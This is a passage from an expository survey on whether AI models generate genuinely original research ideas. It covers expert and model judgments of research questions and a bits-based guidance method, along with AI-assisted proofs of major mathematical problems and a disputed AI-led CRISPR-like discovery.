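The experts said that many of the model's questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and stayed too close to the papers it had read. But when similarity of meaning was measured, the original questions were closer to the earlier papers than the models' questions were, so distance from existing text would have been a poor guide to what the experts valued.

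The human preference may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers reconstructed each original question from a finished paper, knowing its main idea, so the questions may reflect some hindsight. The papers were also well cited, and specialists may have recognised a few. The experts agreed with each other only 60 percent of the time. None of this explains why the two models had such a strong opposite preference.

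Judgments by models also depend on how researchers ask for them. When the two model judges scored each question separately, both put GPT-5.5's best question ahead in 27 percent of cases in the full set. When they saw the questions side by side, the figure rose to 49 percent. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six judges and found that small changes to the prompt changed their accuracy a lot, often more for ideas written by models. Letting the judges look up earlier work or reason for longer helped only a little.

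### Guiding a model to a later idea

Another approach tests whether a model can produce an idea that researchers later published, which avoids having to judge whether the idea is novel. The chance of this in a single attempt is far too small to measure by sampling, but *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, October 2026) presents a way to estimate a lower bound on it.

Their method resembles a game of twenty questions. The model being tested, the generator, writes multiple-choice questions about the hidden idea and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, the guide, is given a summary of the idea and picks the answers. Each answer it picks adds $-\log_2 p$ bits to a total, where $p$ is the probability the generator assigned to that answer. The game ends when the generator submits an idea that a judge accepts as essentially the same as the hidden one. An idea that the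 judge accepts only some of the time adds more to the total.

Suppose three answers had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. They cost 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 in total. A generator that picked its own answers at random, using the same probabilities, would follow this path once in 64 attempts, which is $2^{-6}$. In general, if $K$ is the total cost of a guided game, then

$$P(\text{success without guidance}) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[2^{-K}\right]$$

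Other paths may lead to the same idea, so the true probability could be higher.

Wen and colleagues tested five models on 87 popular deep learning papers from May to September 2026, after removing any that a model could describe from the title alone. Claude Fable 5.1 required the fewest bits per paper, with a median of 69.9, which corresponds to a chance of about one in $10^{21}$. Combining three models reduced the median to 55.8 bits, making the estimated chance 18,000 times higher. Later papers did not require significantly more bits than earlier ones, which is weak evidence that the earlier ones were not in the models' training data.

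These tiny probabilities don't mean that the models can't have good ideas. A human researcher would also be very unlikely to come up with one particular paper from the whole of deep learning, and the study didn't test humans for comparison. Some of the bits only identify the subject. Claude Opus 5's successful games took an average of 72 bits, of which about 12 were used to find the right field and another 44 to find keywords for the missing concepts. Nearly half of the keyword bits came from cases where none of the generator's suggestions was right and it had to work out the first two letters. Those cases are better evidence of a real limit, because the generator had the right general area but did not suggest the concept.

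The number of bits needed can also fall a lot without new pretraining. GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 share a base model, but further training reduced the median from 100.6 to 53.4 bits on a separate set of 40 papers, under a more lenient judge. As with reinforcement learning in mathematics, ideas that were already possible for the earlier model became much more probable.

The test doesn't measure whether a model can recognise its best ideas, as it would need to if it had no guide. A generator that spread its probability over thousands of bad ideas and one good one could still do fairly well, because the guide would steer it to the good one.

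### Research tasks at Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which requires choosing what to explore. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as planning a research project. The researchers graded the models' work by the standards they apply to people, and the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

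Epoch AI published results for newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

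These tasks come from one organisation, and most call for competence more than originality; good employees reuse ideas too. Relying on a first attempt is a more serious weakness for open-ended research, because a system that doesn't look for alternatives has nothing to choose between. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a system that did produce alternatives might still keep the wrong ones.

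## Discoveries made by AI in mathematics and biology

Epoch AI tested models on ordinary research work. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis. Open problems are a good test of whether a system can go beyond its training data, because that data can't contain a proof nobody has found. But a new theorem doesn't always need new ideas. Its proof may apply a known method to a new case, introduce a new method, or define a concept that changes what mathematicians study.

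### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of an error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had been given about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*). Most of the results came from a single prompt (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). About 45 percent of the papers included code for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

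For most of these results, it is hard to say what was new besides the theorem. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem must explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known, and that OpenAI didn't bother to attribute ideas properly. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invite mathematicians to help rewrite the papers, which they say can be hard to follow and have incomplete citations. If a citation is missing, readers may credit the model with a step from somebody else's paper.

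### A new theorem from old ideas

Mathematicians quickly worked through one of the October results, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula estimates the number of primes up to $N$, and its error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. A zero at horizontal position $\sigma$ contributes an error of roughly $N^\sigma$. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter lie on the line $\sigma = 1/2$. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that none has $\sigma$ above some fixed limit below 1. One of OpenAI's papers on it is known as the "11/12 manuscript", presumably after its limit.

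If $N$ is $10^{120}$, there are about $3.6 \times 10^{117}$ primes to count. Ignoring smaller factors, a limit of 11/12 keeps the error below about $10^{110}$, so the formula gets roughly the first seven digits right. A limit of 1/2 keeps the error below about $10^{60}$, so the formula gets nearly half of the 118 digits right. Before October, nobody had proved any limit below 1.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof used hidden connections between old concepts and needed no new ones. Mathematicians had expected such a proof to require new concepts. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed some of those ideas to study cubic Gauss sums, which puzzled mathematicians in the nineteenth century. According to Quanta Magazine (2022), their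 work began with a chance meeting after two decades of little progress on the problem. In Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, Dunn said that seeing the tools in OpenAI's proof was "unexpected".

The theorem was therefore new, although it followed from existing tools. But Dunn and Radziwiłł knew these tools better than anyone and had not seen that they led to this result, so finding the connection was a discovery. In Boden's terms, it is combinational creativity of a very high order. Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker hypothesis.

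### Yang–Mills and the permanent

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it successfully for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. They can calculate with it by replacing continuous space and time with a grid, but a proof of existence has to produce a theory without the grid. On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that the pure theory, without matter, exists in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The other half, a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"), was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

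A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof builds on, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues set out in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). The theorem is still new, since nobody had completed the proof before. But part of the method came from people, and a reader who relied on OpenAI's paper would have overestimated the model's contribution.

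On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI solved another old problem by releasing AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, with versions for Lean (Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent of a matrix, which differ only in the signs of their terms. For a matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. With 20 rows and columns, each is a sum of about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant with only about 2,700 multiplications. Under the theorem, the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

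Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". The problem dates from the late 1970s and most experts expected this answer, so the originality must be in the proofs. Comparing the proofs by the two companies' models could help to identify what is original. If both rely on the same central idea, it was probably easy to reach from the published literature. Two different ideas would suggest that models can find several ways to solve a problem that no one else had solved.

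### How a fluid can break down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water. One Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution for a fluid acted on by an outside force. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that the solution started a debate about how much credit belonged to people and how much to machines. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI heavily to prove the stronger result that blowup can happen without an outside force.

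Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, outlines the strategy. It starts with a flow that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales. Suppose each copy is half the size of the last. The equations then make it run in a quarter of the time and at twice the speed. If the first copy takes one second, all of the infinitely many copies together take

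$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \cdots = \frac{4}{3} \text{ seconds}$$

and the speed has doubled without end by the time they finish. A computer can only build such a flow approximately. The second part of the proof therefore shows that the error is small enough for an exact solution to exist close to the approximate one.

Tao describes this as one of the paths that experts expected to work. The achievement was carrying out an existing plan to prove a new theorem, which can still take a lot of ingenuity because many plausible plans in mathematics fail on the details.

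A computer-checked proof may also differ from the explanation that comes with it. Torres cites work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's September result does not correspond to the written one. Someone who studied the written proof for new ideas would then be studying an argument the computer had not checked.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, the same day as the fluid result, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it only as 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles,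 that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checkers accept every step.

The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov invented around 1969 for a related problem, counting the solutions of an equation in arithmetic modulo a prime. The method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots, where a repeated root counts as many times as it repeats. In $(x-2)^3(x-5)$, for example, the root 2 counts three times and the root 5 once, which makes four, the polynomial's degree. Stepanov's method goes like this:

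1. Build a polynomial that is zero at every solution of the original equation.
2. Arrange for each of these roots to repeat at least $m$ times.
3. Conclude that the equation has at most $d/m$ solutions.

If the polynomial has degree 1,000 and every root repeats 20 times, there can be at most 50 solutions. Without the repetition, the limit would be 1,000.

Nobody knew how to do the same for the ordinary prime numbers. To check that a polynomial's root repeats, one takes the derivative and sees whether it is also zero at that root, but whole numbers don't have derivatives. The new proof instead uses theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another in a different setting. Each lift stands in for one more repetition of the root. For primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million.

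Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach. He already had two ideas, one of them new, working together in a simpler setting, and he steered the search towards a setting where they might work for the primes. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so outsiders should want to see the transcripts before they accept this division of credit. But he has said that he has little mastery of the part of the theory where Claude contributed most, which makes it less likely that he supplied those steps himself.

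It is too early to judge firmly how original the proof is. On a first look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of theorems and conjectures that links number theory to symmetrical functions. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Both remarks fit the view that the proof is a vast recombination of existing work. Two other number theorists, Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano, discussed what its new ideas could make possible. The long chain of lifts is the best candidate for a new method, though its parts are familiar and a shorter proof may not need it.

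### A result that looked too good to be new

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on an earlier attempt at the same problem, in which Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but produced another theorem as a by-product. The theorem built on earlier human work and raised the share of the zeros known to lie on Riemann's line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent.

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces the log of one of the agents involved. About two hours and twenty minutes after receiving its instructions, the agent wrote out the main argument in one go. It then listed ways the argument could be wrong, beginning with "Too strong to be new". The coordinating agent replied, "my prior is that it's wrong".

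Such doubt is sensible because most surprising proofs of famous statements are wrong. But a system that kept only the arguments its own judge rated plausible might have dropped this one. In this case, the agents requested further checks, people examined the work, and a Lean version later confirmed it.

### Whether human mathematics would pass the same test

Every proof recombines existing material, and a Lean proof consists entirely of permitted steps from definitions and earlier theorems. If using only existing rules counted against originality, no proof by a person could be original either. A sceptic needs a stricter standard, such as requiring a method or definition that nobody had used before.

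Much of the best human mathematics would only partly pass that test. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, he relied on a link that others had found between Fermat's equation and a different kind of curve, and on decades of theory about those curves. He also introduced a technique for moving between two kinds of mathematical object, which number theorists have used ever since. Most published papers instead extend a known method or apply it somewhere new, as the quasi-Riemann proof did, and mathematicians still count them as contributions.

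Length and obscurity don't distinguish AI proofs from human ones either. The human proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages across hundreds of papers, and very few people have ever understood all of it. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft.

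People have so far been better than AI systems at making a proof useful to others. Wiles's technique spread because he and other mathematicians could explain it. Tao (2026) warned in September that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The answer has little direct use for predicting weather or designing aircraft, so most of the value lies in what people learn while finding it. A theorem with an unreadable proof may be a poor "stepping stone", as open-endedness researchers use the term.

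Later events partly address this worry. Experts had unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, proposed using AI to help people understand another recent argument, which rules out Siegel zeros, a hypothetical kind of exception to a more general Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's October release had also included a proof of that result. Alpöge recognised OpenAI's proof as Stepanov's method without the repeated roots, and six weeks later he and Claude had a version with repeated roots. One AI-generated proof had therefore helped lead to a much greater one, although a person had to recognise the method it used.

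### A discovery with a disputed origin

The strongest recent claim in biology is harder to assess because researchers disagree about where the finding came from. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and scientists have adapted it to edit genes. The search amounted to more than two years of continuous work by a single agent.

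Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

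If both statements are true, the two groups may have found the same thing in the same data. The DNA sequences were available to anyone, and independent discovery is common in science. In that case, the agents found something that was not in the published literature, even though they were not the first to find it.

Human guidance would matter more in judging how much the agents discovered themselves. If they were told to "look for enzymes of this type next to repeated sequences of this length", rather than to "look for anything unusual in these databases", the instruction already contained most of the idea and left them a large but routine search. The full set of prompts, including any from earlier failed attempts, would show which kind of instruction they received.

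Researchers could also test for a leak by asking the same model about the enzyme system without giving it access to the databases. If it could describe unpublished details, some of the information must have reached it in training. If the model's training ended before the Copenhagen team shared its work, the leak could not have happened that way. A fresh set of agents could then repeat the search with only a general instruction. If they also succeeded, that would be good evidence that they didn't need a hint.

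The discovery was still at an early stage as of early October, because nobody knew what the enzyme system does. Computers can find a pattern in sequences, but working out its function requires laboratory experiments. CRISPR changed biology only after scientists had done such experiments.

### What the results imply for fixed models

OpenAI's October results are the most relevant to the dispute about fixed models, because most of them involved little human guidance. They show that a model trained on existing text can produce results that people haven't already worked out. They don't show what a model can do in one pass, since a single prompt can start many attempts or a long process with tools.

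A defender of the convex hull argument could reply that the quasi-Riemann proof lies inside the hull because it combines published ideas. That would preserve the argument but make it much less interesting, because a hull containing proofs that experts had failed to find for more than 160 years would not be much of a restriction in mathematics. The information argument does not rule out these results, since the axioms already determine which theorems are true.

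Such systems don't seem to be completely limited by published beliefs either. Quanta Magazine describes another case in which Alpöge used AI to find a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois Chicago did enough of the computations to be convinced that the object exists.

Selection is a reasonable concern with a list of successes, because a model that fails on 91 percent of problems may be solving only those that happen to suit it. The concern applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign of very capable AI, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A week before the proof, forecasters were still expecting one around 2035. However, the proof came from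 months of work by a model, an expert and a proof checker together, so it is weaker evidence of what a fixed model can do without help.

In all the major cases, people posed the problem. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and OpenAI's model worked through a list of about 4,000 questions. The August theorem is a small exception, because Claude was trying to prove one statement and found that it could prove a different one. Mathematicians do this all the time, but it is a much smaller achievement than posing a question that others work on for a century.

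None of these systems has founded a new field, and nobody could know yet if one had. Kekulé's ring became important because chemists spent decades discovering what else it explained. If mathematicians in ten years are studying long chains of theta lifts for their own sake, the Riemann proof will have contributed a new concept as well as a theorem. If they have replaced the chains with a two-page argument from 1970s number theory, the proof will look more like the quasi-Riemann proof, which made a connection that people had missed but could have made.
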